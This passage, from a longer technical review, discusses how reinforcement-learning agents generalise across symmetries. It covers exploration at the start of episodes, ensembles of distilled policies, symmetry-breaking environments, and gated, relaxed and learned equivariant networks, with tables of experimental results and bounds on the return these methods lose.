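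The Explore-Go method begins each training episode with a phase of pure exploration that ignores reward. The phase lasts a random number of steps between 0 and a maximum, K. The main agent then takes over, treats its current state as the start state, and trains only on what happens next. This widens the range of start states, as the helpers and restarts did in the relay experiments, but doesn't require placing the agent directly in a stored state.

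On the cross, the exploring policy moved at random for up to eight steps. Ordinary PPO solved the training games almost perfectly but did not perform reliably when the background was white. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly and reached a similar training score, but it did significantly better on the white background across 100 runs.

### Coverage and correct answers

The later paper explains why the main agent does not train on the exploration steps. A value-based algorithm such as DQN learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state. An exploring agent often doesn't take the action its policy would choose in that next state, so the estimate goes untested. More exploration can therefore add more states with wrong values.

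Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a grid world where an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. The agent trained on 200 layouts and was tested on 200 others it could not reach during training. Adding random moves to DQN's stored experience barely affected its training score and slightly improved its test score, but made its value estimates less accurate. Another method, which runs parallel copies of the agent that explore to different degrees throughout training, covered more combinations of state and action than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in new layouts. Explore-Go's test performance also fell when the researchers added its exploration steps to its training data. They acknowledge that these comparisons do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

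Results from the two papers vary a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Algorithm | Effect of Explore-Go in unreachable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped grid | PPO | clear improvement |
| Four Rooms | DQN and PPO | clear improvement |
| Finding an object in a 3D labyrinth (ViZDoom) | a version of PPO with memory | clear improvement |
| Turning an object with a finger, from camera images | SAC with cropped images | clear improvement |
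| The same finger task and Reacher, from numerical states | SAC | slight, of doubtful significance |
| Procgen, 16 video games | PPO | possibly better in 3, possibly worse in 2, no significant difference in 11 |

The evidence is weakest for continuous control from numerical states, where most of the failures in rotated and mirrored poses occur. In Procgen, Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent explored poorly. In the three games that seemed to benefit, other objects move by themselves, so the state changes even when the player hardly moves. Explore-Go also uses part of its budget on steps the main agent doesn't learn from, so it can slow training without any benefit.

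### An arm that practises at four angles

A network can ignore a background colour simply by not using some of its inputs. Rotation is harder because it changes most of the inputs at once. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) studies rotation with a version of Reacher in which the shoulder of the two-link arm sits on a circle around the target. The shoulder occupies four positions, 90 degrees apart, in training and can be anywhere on the circle in the test. The arm cannot move its own shoulder, so the positions in between are unreachable during training.

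The policy receives the x and y coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand, measured from the target. If the whole arm turns about the target, these coordinates change but the correct joint torques do not. The inputs were not normalised, so the network had to learn to ignore the change.

The networks learned by policy distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the actions of an existing policy, the teacher, instead of learning from rewards. The teacher was a handwritten rule that applies one pair of torques for 12 steps and another pair afterwards, which is optimal from the arm's standard starting pose. The experiment therefore tests what a network learns from correct actions at a few angles when it does not have to find those actions itself.

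To measure how well the training angles cover the circle, Weltevrede and colleagues use a quantity κ from earlier work by Gerken and Kessel. Let G be all the rotations, B those that occur in training, and ψ(g) the matrix that applies rotation g to a state. Then

κ = max over g in G of [ min over b in B of ‖ψ(g) − ψ(b)‖ ].

κ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to its nearest training rotation. The distance between two matrices is the furthest apart they can send the same vector of length 1. For two rotations of the plane that differ by an angle δ, it is 2 sin(δ/2). The matrix for this arm applies the same rotation to the shoulder, elbow and hand, so the same formula holds. With training positions 90 degrees apart, the worst case is 45 degrees from the nearest one, so κ = 2 sin 22.5° = 0.77. With positions 45 degrees apart, κ is 0.39.

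The table gives average returns for a single network over 20 runs.

| Shoulder positions in training | κ | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, at 180-degree steps | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4, at 90-degree steps | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8, at 45-degree steps | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The optimal return is the same at every angle, so a lower return at the test angles means the policy performs worse there. After learning to act perfectly at four training angles, the network lost on average a third of the available return elsewhere on the circle. With eight training angles, it lost almost none.

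That is good evidence that denser experience helps, but it doesn't quite show that the network learned the symmetry. With eight positions, no test angle is more than 22.5 degrees from a training angle, so the network could succeed by interpolating between the answers it knows. A network that had learned the symmetry from one quarter of the circle would also succeed in the other three, but evenly spaced training angles don't test this. The cheetah that always started at one heading and failed at the opposite one gives little reason to expect that a network trained on one quarter would succeed.

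### Why averaging many networks helps

Weltevrede and colleagues also trained several networks on the same data from different random initial weights and averaged their actions. With four training positions, the test return rose from 0.78 for one network to 0.86 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred.

Gerken and Kessel's theory, which concerns the average of infinitely many infinitely wide networks, explains the improvement. In a new state, this average is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights depend on how similar the new state is to each training state. Turning two states together leaves their similarity unchanged, so turning the new state by 90 degrees has the same effect as turning every training state by 90 degrees the other way. If the data contains each state at all four angles, this only swaps the copies of each state. All four copies have the same correct answer, so the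 average action stays the same.

The average over networks is therefore exactly invariant under quarter-turns at every stage of training, even in states the agent never visits. This qualifies the criticism that augmentation cannot enforce symmetry in such states. Averaging cancels the directional biases that come from random initial weights, but a single network can retain them, so it has no such guarantee.

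For a rotation that falls between the training angles, the turned training states miss each other slightly. The miss is at most κ times the length of the state vector, which leads to

|π̄(s) − π̄(gs)| ≤ κ C(s),

where π̄ is the average policy and C(s) does not depend on g. Since the correct action is the same in both states, the left-hand side is the equivariance error.

Weltevrede and colleagues turn this into a bound on the return lost in the test. With a probability that can be set in advance, an average of N networks satisfies

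J∗ − J ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))] · (κC₁ + C₂/√N).

J∗ is the optimal return, and J is the return of the averaged policy. L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change with their inputs. C₁ and C₂ depend on the networks, the data and the states that an optimal policy visits in the test. Adding networks shrinks only the last term, whereas adding training angles shrinks κ. In the experiment, one network trained at eight angles scored 1.11, while a hundred networks trained at four angles scored 0.98.

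The bound holds only under strong assumptions. The teacher must be optimal in every training episode, the networks must be infinitely wide, and the action must be a single number. The same action must also be correct in every rotated copy, which excludes mirror symmetry. Finally, γL_T(1 + L_π) must be less than 1. If a small deviation grows by 10 percent per step, as it might for a robot that is tipping over, L_T is at least 1.1. With γ = 0.99, the condition then fails even for a policy that ignores the state. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the bound could be too large to mean anything. The returns measured with networks of ordinary size are better evidence.

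### Random variety against rotated copies

In a second version of the task, both the arm's shoulder position and its starting pose vary. Each of the four training positions has its own random pose, so the training episodes are no longer rotated copies of each other. The teacher was a SAC agent trained on the full range of positions and poses, and single networks learned to imitate it from three sets of starting states.

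| Starting states in the data | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Four shoulder positions, one random pose at each | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| The same four poses, each at all four positions | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| The original four, plus 12 with new random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Random variety helped as much as exact rotated copies. Weltevrede and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits of augmentation go well beyond teaching a particular symmetry. But one of the two larger datasets contains four poses at every position, while the other contains 16 poses at one position each. The test varies both position and pose, so the datasets may have helped equally for different reasons, one by preparing the policies for new angles and the other by preparing them for new poses. The policies still earned less than half of their training return in the test, so 16 starting states did not teach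 them much about rotation.

The results were more encouraging in Four Rooms, which has no obvious symmetry. The teacher, PPO with Explore-Go, scored 0.92 in its training layouts and 0.74 in new ones. Ten networks learned to copy the teacher from a wide range of explored start states, and their averaged outputs did significantly better than the teacher in new layouts. Collecting the data for the copies added only about 12 percent to the teacher's training steps.

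Training on the correct actions mattered here too. With a dataset drawn half from the teacher's own runs and half from an exploring policy, the networks did well when they learned what the teacher would have done in each state, but badly when they imitated the recorded actions, many of which came from the exploring policy.

### Symmetries that appear unprompted

An agent might also discover a symmetry without anyone arranging its data for that purpose. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) looks for signs of this inside trained networks. Its main task is a maze, modelled on one used in mouse experiments, in which six successive two-way choices lead to a goal. Many of the maze's states are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism. For example, the two halves of a side branch that doesn't contain the goal are interchangeable.

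They trained DQN and PPO agents whose networks were identical except for the output layers. They then recorded the network's activity for each state of the maze and compared pairs of states by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two activity patterns point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. DQN represented equivalent states similarly but not states that merely share a best action, and PPO did the reverse.

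Equivalent pairs and pairs that share a best action overlap, but not enough to explain the difference. Of all pairs, 2.4 percent are equivalent and 30 percent share a best action. Because 62 percent of the equivalent pairs also share a best action, DQN's network was bound to show some similarity by action. But only 5 percent of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent.

DQN also replays old experience, while PPO does not. To separate the effect of replay from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA, on a smaller maze. SARSA learns values, as DQN does, but from the current policy's experience, as PPO does. Its representations resembled DQN's, so in this maze the symmetry that appeared depended on the learning objective, not on wider stored experience. In both DQN and PPO, the characteristic pattern emerged before performance peaked.

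The same contrast appeared in Cartpole, which has left-right symmetry, and in Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry. Computing an exact reduction of these tasks is intractable, so Halvagal and colleagues used mirrored pairs of states as an incomplete substitute. In transfer experiments on selected Atari games, the algorithms that had learned the environment's symmetries did better than those whose representations were organised by action.

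Equivalent states have equal optimal values, so a network that learns to predict values will tend to group them even if it has learned nothing about transformations. Halvagal and colleagues note that grouping by value and grouping by symmetry coincide in this maze. The measurements are therefore not enough to conclude that value-based agents learn symmetry and policy gradient agents don't.

Similar representations also do not guarantee symmetric behaviour. Suppose a cart-pole controller stores the pole's lean as a signed number and pushes in proportion to it. Its representations of mirrored states are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1, yet its pushes are equivariant. If those representations were identical, it could not push in opposite directions. PPO's low similarity between mirrored states therefore does not show that it acts asymmetrically, and DQN's high similarity does not show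 that it acts correctly. Finding out what an agent would do in states it has never visited requires testing its actions there, because similar representations of the states it knows do not reveal this.

### Fewer states to learn

An agent can apply its experience to more states if it treats many situations as one. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study this with a version of the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid and learns after each step only whether it has come closer to the goal. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and farther away in the test, so the start states do not overlap. An agent that learned a separate action for every position would not have learned what to do from the new starting positions. One that compresses its recent moves and feedback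 into eight abstract states, each standing for a direction of movement, can use the same rule at any distance.

Their main theorem bounds the return lost in the test by the sum of two kinds of error. An approximation error arises when the abstraction merges situations that need different treatment. An estimation error arises when the abstract problem in the test differs from the one in training. With further assumptions, they show how the bound depends on the number n of abstract states and the number T of training steps. One of its terms, which reflects abstract states that training missed, is

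(n − 1) / (T + n − 1).

After 1,000 steps, this term is about 0.01 with 11 abstract states and 0.5 with 1,001. Another term shrinks as the number of abstract states grows, because a finer abstraction merges fewer situations by mistake. The best number balances the two terms. In the game of hot and cold, remembering only the last one or two steps led to many more bad moves than remembering the last four.

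One term of the bound does not shrink with more training. If the abstract problem differs between training and test, even an agent with unlimited data learns only how to solve the training problem. This limits what any learning algorithm can achieve by training from a fixed set of start states.

A known symmetry is one way to reduce the number of states, but this theory covers only some symmetries. The abstraction assigns one action to each abstract state, so it can merge positions on a flat floor but not a left-leaning and a right-leaning pole, which need opposite forces. The abstraction also has to be chosen beforehand. Mustakim and Lehnert show why a small set of abstract states would help, but leave open how an agent could find one by trial and error. Their formula also assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and in the test are drawn at random, which simplifies the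 proof but does not describe a walking robot.

### How far coverage goes on a humanoid

Engineers can now put a lot of variety into the training of humanoid robots. In *RPL*, Zhang, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1 to walk forwards and backwards over difficult ground while carrying loads. They first used PPO in simulation to train a separate expert for each type of terrain. The terrain included slopes of up to 37 degrees, stairs with steps 5 to 27 centimetres high, and stepping stones with gaps of 5 to 70 centimetres. They simulated the loads by applying vertical forces to the robot's hands.

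A single network then learned to copy all the experts, using images from simulated depth cameras with delays, noise and missing data. The training method was DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, so the data includes the states that the learner's own mistakes produce.

The real robot walked in both directions over 20-degree slopes, three staircases and stepping stones 60 centimetres apart, carrying a 2-kilogram load. Most of these conditions were well within the training ranges. One staircase had steps 22 centimetres deep, slightly less than the 25 to 30 centimetres used in training, so the policy also worked slightly outside its training range.

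Even with all this variety, Zhang and colleagues added mirrored copies of the experts' training data to encourage a symmetric gait. They also randomly hid the sides of the depth images to prepare the robot for narrower terrain than it had met in simulation. These design decisions don't show what would have gone wrong otherwise, but they suggest that engineers with ample simulated experience still expect to have to supply some regularities by hand.

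### Where practice stops

Wider experience can teach skills that symmetry cannot provide, such as getting up from the floor. It can also teach regularities that nobody has specified, as it did with the coloured backgrounds. Where every relevant state is reachable, a policy trained in all of them doesn't need to treat some as copies of others.

The amount of training needed depends on how many rotated copies of each situation the policy has to learn. For n evenly spaced rotations, κ is 2 sin(90°/n), so halving it takes about twice as many angles, and bringing it below 0.01 takes 315. A robot that has to learn 100 postures at eight headings each has 800 cases to practise, but only 100 if rotation is built into its network or removed from its observations.

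ANYmal pushed the cube with the same two legs even though the cube had appeared on every side of it. Each situation has only one mirror image, so practising on both sides should have been enough. The rotated arm had a teacher that gave the same correct torques at every angle, but a robot that learns from rewards has to produce its own examples, and ANYmal's came mostly from one pair of legs. Putting the cube in more places would probably not have changed that.

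## Whether built-in symmetry helps when the real symmetry is imperfect

An equivariant network would have kept ANYmal from always pushing with the same two legs. But its design relies on the robot's legs being interchangeable, which is never quite true of a real machine. If that assumption is wrong, training cannot correct it, because the network cannot represent the right policy.

### What breaks a symmetry

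Either of the two symmetry conditions can fail. The transitions are asymmetric if motors are worn or unequal, an obstacle stands on one side, or a joint reaches its limit sooner in one direction. The reward is asymmetric if it includes a term that is larger for moving one way. Some asymmetries are local, such as a wall that affects only an agent beside it. Others affect every state, as when gravity breaks the symmetry under rotations that tip a robot over.

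Suppose a cart needs a force of 3 to keep a leaning pole from falling, whichever way it leans, but its motor delivers only half of any leftward command. The correct commands are then 3 to the right and 6 to the left. An equivariant policy has to use the same number in both directions. The number with the smallest total squared error in delivered force is 3.6, which delivers 3.6 to the right and 1.8 to the left. The policy therefore pushes too hard to the right and too gently to the left, and more data won't change that. The ideal policy's equivariance error here is 3, the difference between its two commands.

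Whether a symmetry is broken also depends on what the state includes. A wall breaks rotation symmetry if the state omits its position. Including the position restores the symmetry, just as including the target direction did for the Ant, but the restored symmetry may not help if the agent can't reach the symmetric states. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) describes a robot that can sense which way its floor slopes. The symmetry is of no use to this robot because it can never reach the mirrored state, where the floor slopes the other way.

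### How one wall distorts distant values

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a local break in symmetry affects value estimates elsewhere. It compares the real environment with a symmetric version made by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over all equivalent states and actions.

Two mirrored corridors, each with a reward of 1 at the far end, show the effect. A wall blocks the left corridor, and an agent that starts there cannot cross to the other. In the averaged environment, the step that the wall blocks succeeds half the time in both corridors. If the cell beyond the wall has value v and γ is 0.99, the cell in front of it has a value V that satisfies

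V = 0.99 (½v + ½V), which gives V = 0.98v.

Its true value in the left corridor is zero. The error propagates backwards through the Bellman equation, so the estimate is still 0.89v ten cells further from the wall. If the left corridor has a side door with a reward of 0.5, the agent walks past it and pushes against the wall. A symmetric table of values trained on equal amounts of experience from both corridors converges to these numbers.

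Chang and colleagues bound the damage in general. Let ε_R(s, a) be the difference between the real and averaged rewards, and ε_P(s, a) half the total difference between the real and averaged transition probabilities. One application of the Bellman equation then introduces an error of at most

δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_P(s, a),

where V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Repeated applications can enlarge the error, but the optimal Q-values of the two environments never differ by more than

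max δ / (1 − γ).

The bound explains how a local break in symmetry can have distant effects, but it is usually far too loose to predict their size. In the corridors the bound is 9,900, although no value there exceeds 1. A figure from Chang and colleagues is better evidence. They computed the optimal values for a small grid with obstacles and compared each state's value with that of its rotated copy. The differences spread outwards from the obstacles, and an equivariant agent trained on the grid made wrong moves.

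### A small offset and a large one

Experiments are needed to find how large a break in symmetry can be before building the symmetry in does more harm than good. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tested this with a game called CarFlag. A car starts somewhere in a 50-step corridor with a green flag at one end and a red flag at the other. Reaching the green flag gives a reward of 1, and reaching the red flag gives a reward of −1. The car learns which end is green only by visiting an information point, normally in the middle of the corridor. Moving that point off centre breaks the mirror symmetry. A two-dimensional version hides the goal's position in the same way and has rotational symmetry.

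Nguyen and colleagues trained two agents with memory, one equivariant and one ordinary, in each altered game. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes after training, averaged over four runs.

| Game | Offset of the information point | Equivariant agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −5 | 95 | 72 |
| Corridor | +5 | 99 | 76 |
| Corridor | −10 | 51 | 78 |
| Corridor | +10 | 44 | 70 |
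| Two-dimensional grid | −1 | 58 | 38 |
| Two-dimensional grid | +1 | 71 | 30 |
| Two-dimensional grid | −2 | 38 | 31 |
| Two-dimensional grid | +2 | 41 | 28 |

The corridor's geometry suggests why the larger offset does so much harm. With the information point at +10, cars that start at −5 and +5 should both go right, but an equivariant policy must send them in opposite directions. This conflict affects every start within 10 steps of the centre, or 40 percent of the corridor, compared with 20 percent for an offset of 5. A car with memory can turn back after searching in the wrong place, but an episode lasts only 50 steps, so a long detour may leave too little time to reach the flag.

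In the grid, the equivariant agent outperformed the ordinary agent at every offset tried, though its lead shrank as the offset grew. In the corridor, the ordinary agent's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points at an offset of 5. Even so, the reversal at an offset of 10 appears in both directions. Building in an imperfect symmetry can therefore help, because the faster learning may outweigh the mistakes the symmetry forces.

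### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

Chang and colleagues try to keep the faster learning and avoid the forced mistakes. Their agents contain an equivariant network and an ordinary one, and a learned gate chooses between them. If λ(s, a) is 1 where the agent uses the ordinary network and 0 elsewhere, the bound on the value error contains (1 − λ)δ instead of δ, and a perfect gate would reduce that term to zero.

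The method finds the regions where the symmetry breaks by training two more networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary. In the corridors, the equivariant predictor can only learn that the critical step succeeds half the time, while the ordinary one can learn that it always fails on the left and always succeeds on the right. The method flags state-action pairs where the two predictions are unusually far apart, and the gate learns to recognise such pairs. The policy has a separate gate, which depends only on the state and switches to the ordinary network if any available action looks asymmetric.

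The first tests used a 15 by 15 grid with up to 40 obstacles that the state did not include. Without obstacles, the gate stayed almost entirely on the equivariant network, and the agent learned as well as a fully equivariant one. As obstacles were added, the fully equivariant agent deteriorated fastest and the gated agent kept performing well. The gated agent also did best when half the obstacles became passable but carried a penalty, which breaks only the reward's symmetry. When 35 percent of moves went astray at random, the fully equivariant agent recovered somewhat, because a stray move sometimes took it past an obstacle.

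Results in continuous control were less uniform. All the agents in the next table learned with SAC.

| Task | Symmetry built in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | the four legs change places in a circle | gated agent clearly best |
| Hopper | front and back | gated agent learned fastest, but ordinary SAC finished slightly higher |
| Swimmer | left and right | equivariant agents finished highest |
| Fetch arm, reaching a point | all rotations in space | gated and equivariant agents about equal |
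| UR5e arm, matching a position and orientation | all rotations in space | gated agent best, equivariant agents unstable or failed |

On three of these five tasks, another method equalled or beat the gated agent, although Chang and colleagues describe it as consistently better than the alternatives. The Hopper's result makes sense, since it is rewarded for moving forwards and a symmetry between front and back contradicts that at every step. The Ant's symmetry is also only approximate. It moves each leg's readings to the next leg but leaves the torso's velocity unchanged, while actually rotating a moving robot would rotate its velocity too.

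The gate's designer must choose how strong a disagreement has to be to count as a broken symmetry. The Ant did better when few pairs counted as broken, while the Fetch arm did better when many did. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra networks lengthen training and that the method helps little when the symmetry is broken everywhere.

### Loosening the symmetry everywhere

Another option is a single network that starts out symmetric and can become less so as it learns. *Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the aim with a version of Reacher, the two-link arm, in which wear has made the first joint respond more strongly to positive torques. In a mirrored state, the policy should still reverse its torques but also adjust their size.

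They make this possible by relaxing each equivariant layer. The earlier two-knee layer had the weights [a b; b a]. A relaxed version multiplies everything that comes from the left knee by w₁ and everything that comes from the right knee by w₂:

[w₁a w₂b; w₁b w₂a].

If w₁ = w₂, the layer is exactly equivariant. Training starts with them equal and can move them apart if that fits the data better. On perfectly symmetric data, they stay equal.

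Park and colleagues also prove that a nearly symmetric environment has nearly symmetric optimal values. If equivalent state-action pairs differ by at most ε_R in reward and ε_P in transitions, their optimal Q-values differ by at most

(ε_R + γ ρ ε_P) / (1 − γ),

where ρ depends on how much the optimal value function varies. This supports using nearly symmetric networks, but it uses the worst mismatch anywhere in the environment. One wall therefore loosens the guarantee for every state, whereas Chang and colleagues' gate confines the correction to the states near it.

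The experiments tilted gravity, or made the simulator repeat or reverse the agent's action in part of the state space. They did not include the worn joint. The agents learned from camera images. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes for the best policy each method produced.

| Task | Approximately equivariant | Exactly equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 389 | 522 | 309 |
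| Acrobot, tilted gravity | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| Cart-pole | 876 | 881 | 881 |
| Cart-pole, repeated actions | 859 | 749 | 855 |
| Ball in a cup | 961 | 958 | 970 |
| Ball in a cup, tilted gravity | 969 | 966 | 959 |
| Reacher | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| Reacher, reversed actions | 757 | 707 | 243 |

The relaxed network had the highest average on all four altered tasks, but it beat the exact network by a wide margin only on Acrobot and cart-pole. On the altered cart-pole, an ordinary network did almost as well as the relaxed one. On the unaltered Acrobot, Park and colleagues' best relaxed policy scored a quarter less than their best exact one, although they report that relaxation does not reduce performance when the symmetry is exact.

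On Reacher, the exact network did well even though the simulator reversed its actions over a quarter of the inner joint's range. Park and colleagues suggest that the network could detect the reversal from the three successive images it received. If so, the observation included the asymmetry, and the network could respond to it without breaking its own symmetry.

Chang and colleagues included a version of this method in their comparison, and it was unstable or failed on the UR5e arm. But their version used the relaxation in a different type of network, so the result may not apply to the original method.

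### Learning how to correct the mirrored action

Abreu and colleagues took a third approach in 2023. Like the mirror loss, their method penalizes asymmetric actions, but it adjusts the definition of a mirrored action during training. If one motor has 65 percent of its normal strength and its counterpart has 85 percent, a command for the first must be multiplied by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76, to have the same effect through the second. The method estimates such factors by fitting straight lines to the policy's actions in visited states and in mirrored copies of those states.

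This procedure is somewhat circular because it measures the policy's behavior rather than the motors themselves. If the policy has learned to limp, the fit could treat the limp as a property of the robot. The estimates still moved towards the true values. When motor strengths ranged from 65 to 135 percent, the average error of the factors fell from 0.282 to 0.031. With a range of 30 to 170 percent, it fell from 0.503 to 0.128.

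The test robot was a four-legged ant that had to walk in eight directions without turning its body. Abreu and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, PPO with an improved mirror loss, and PPO with their adaptive method. Each figure is the highest average return during training, over 12 runs, when the robot was tested in all eight directions.

| Robot | Directions in training | PPO | Mirror loss | Adaptive method |
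|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal motors | 8 | 892 | 2,082 | 2,183 |
| Motor commands scaled to 65–135% | 8 | 891 | 1,975 | 2,180 |
| Motor commands scaled to 30–170% | 8 | 920 | 1,149 | 1,705 |
| Two heavier feet | 8 | 449 | 1,265 | 1,689 |
| Two heavier feet | 4 | 373 | 702 | 1,157 |
| Equal motors | 2 | 824 | 2,078 | 2,580 |

The ordinary mirror loss assumes a perfectly symmetric robot, yet it beat plain PPO in every case, even when some motors were more than five times as strong as others. An imperfect symmetry also helped in the small-offset version of CarFlag. But the mirror loss's advantage over PPO shrank from 133 percent with equal motors to 25 percent with the most unequal ones, and the adaptive method kept much more of the benefit.

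The comparison somewhat favours the symmetry methods, because Abreu and colleagues tuned those methods' settings by hand for each scenario but used fixed settings for PPO. Learned corrections can't explain the adaptive method's lead with equal motors, because they were switched off in that scenario. The method can also represent only simple corrections, and Abreu and colleagues found the results "underwhelming" when they simulated a 5-degree slope that the robot could not sense.

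### A symmetry that the camera hides

Sometimes the physical symmetry holds, but its effect on the robot's observations is hard to specify. If a drawer turns by 90 degrees on a table, the robot should turn its pulling motion by 90 degrees as well. But if a camera views the table from an angle, the new image isn't a rotated copy of the old one, so a designer cannot easily write down how the pixels change.

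*MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns this transformation from recorded data. The designer specifies the group, here rotations in the plane. One set of networks transforms the image, the action and the next image of each recorded step, and leaves the reward unchanged. Another network learns to distinguish transformed steps from real ones, and the first set learns to make them indistinguishable. Training also penalizes the first set when two transformations in a row differ from the single combined transformation, or when a transformation followed by its inverse does not restore the original. Changing nothing would satisfy all these requirements, so another penalty discourages it.

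Liu and colleagues used the learned transformations to average a policy over equivalent views and tested it on four simulated tasks: opening a drawer, closing a drawer, dropping a cube and lifting a hammer. The averaged policy's mean success rate was 85.1 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for the same method without symmetry. The largest gain was 9.7 percentage points, for dropping the cube.

The policies were trained by imitation learning, copying recorded behaviour and never learning from reward, so the gain does not show how learned symmetries would affect reinforcement learning. The transformations were also inexact. The error in combining two of them was 61 percent lower than with an earlier method, but far from zero.

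### What a looser symmetry gives up

All these methods learn the asymmetry from experience, so they can't correct for it in states the agent hasn't visited. If the two-dimensional controller that trains only from e₁ = (1, 0) has exact rotation symmetry, K has the form [p −q; q p]. Training then finds the ideal controller, −I, which also acts correctly at e₂ = (0, 1).

We can relax this form as Park and colleagues relax a layer, by giving each column its own scale: [w₁p −w₂q; w₁q w₂p]. Both scales start at 1, and p and q start at 0. Training from e₁ in very small steps ends with w₁ = 1.27, p = −0.79 and q = 0, while w₂ stays at 1 because the second coordinate is always zero. The product w₁p is −1, so the controller is perfect at e₁, but at e₂ it makes only 79 percent of the ideal push. The table gives the controller's cost over 20 steps from e₂, on a scale where the lowest possible cost is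 1.

| Controller trained from e₁ only | Perfect motors | Second motor at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 21 |
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Relaxed | 1.05 | 1.58 |

The relaxed controller keeps most of the benefit of symmetry, but without a guarantee. Even when the second motor is worn, which is the situation relaxation is meant for, it does worse than the exact controller because its training data contained no evidence of the wear. If training also includes e₂, the relaxed controller does better. It can then reach a cost of 1 from both starts, while the exact controller has to compromise, with costs of about 1.06 and 1.17.

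Chang and colleagues' gates have a similar weakness. They are ordinary networks, so training does not determine their output in states the agent has never visited. A gate might switch to the ordinary policy in such states, or switch in one state but not in its mirror image. The experiments measured learning speed and returns in the training environment, so they don't show how often this happens. MIRROR's transformations also depend on which states the data covers. They have to turn recorded steps into steps that resemble other recorded steps, so if the drawer always faces the same way in the data, MIRROR could not learn what it looks like from behind.

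The ant with heavier feet provides the most direct evidence, because Abreu and colleagues tested it in directions it had not trained in. They chose four training directions because two would have left some symmetric states unvisited, making it impossible to fit the corrections. With four, the adaptive method scored 65 percent more than the mirror loss across all eight directions. The robot could learn how its legs differed without practising every direction, as long as it practised enough of them to compare the legs.
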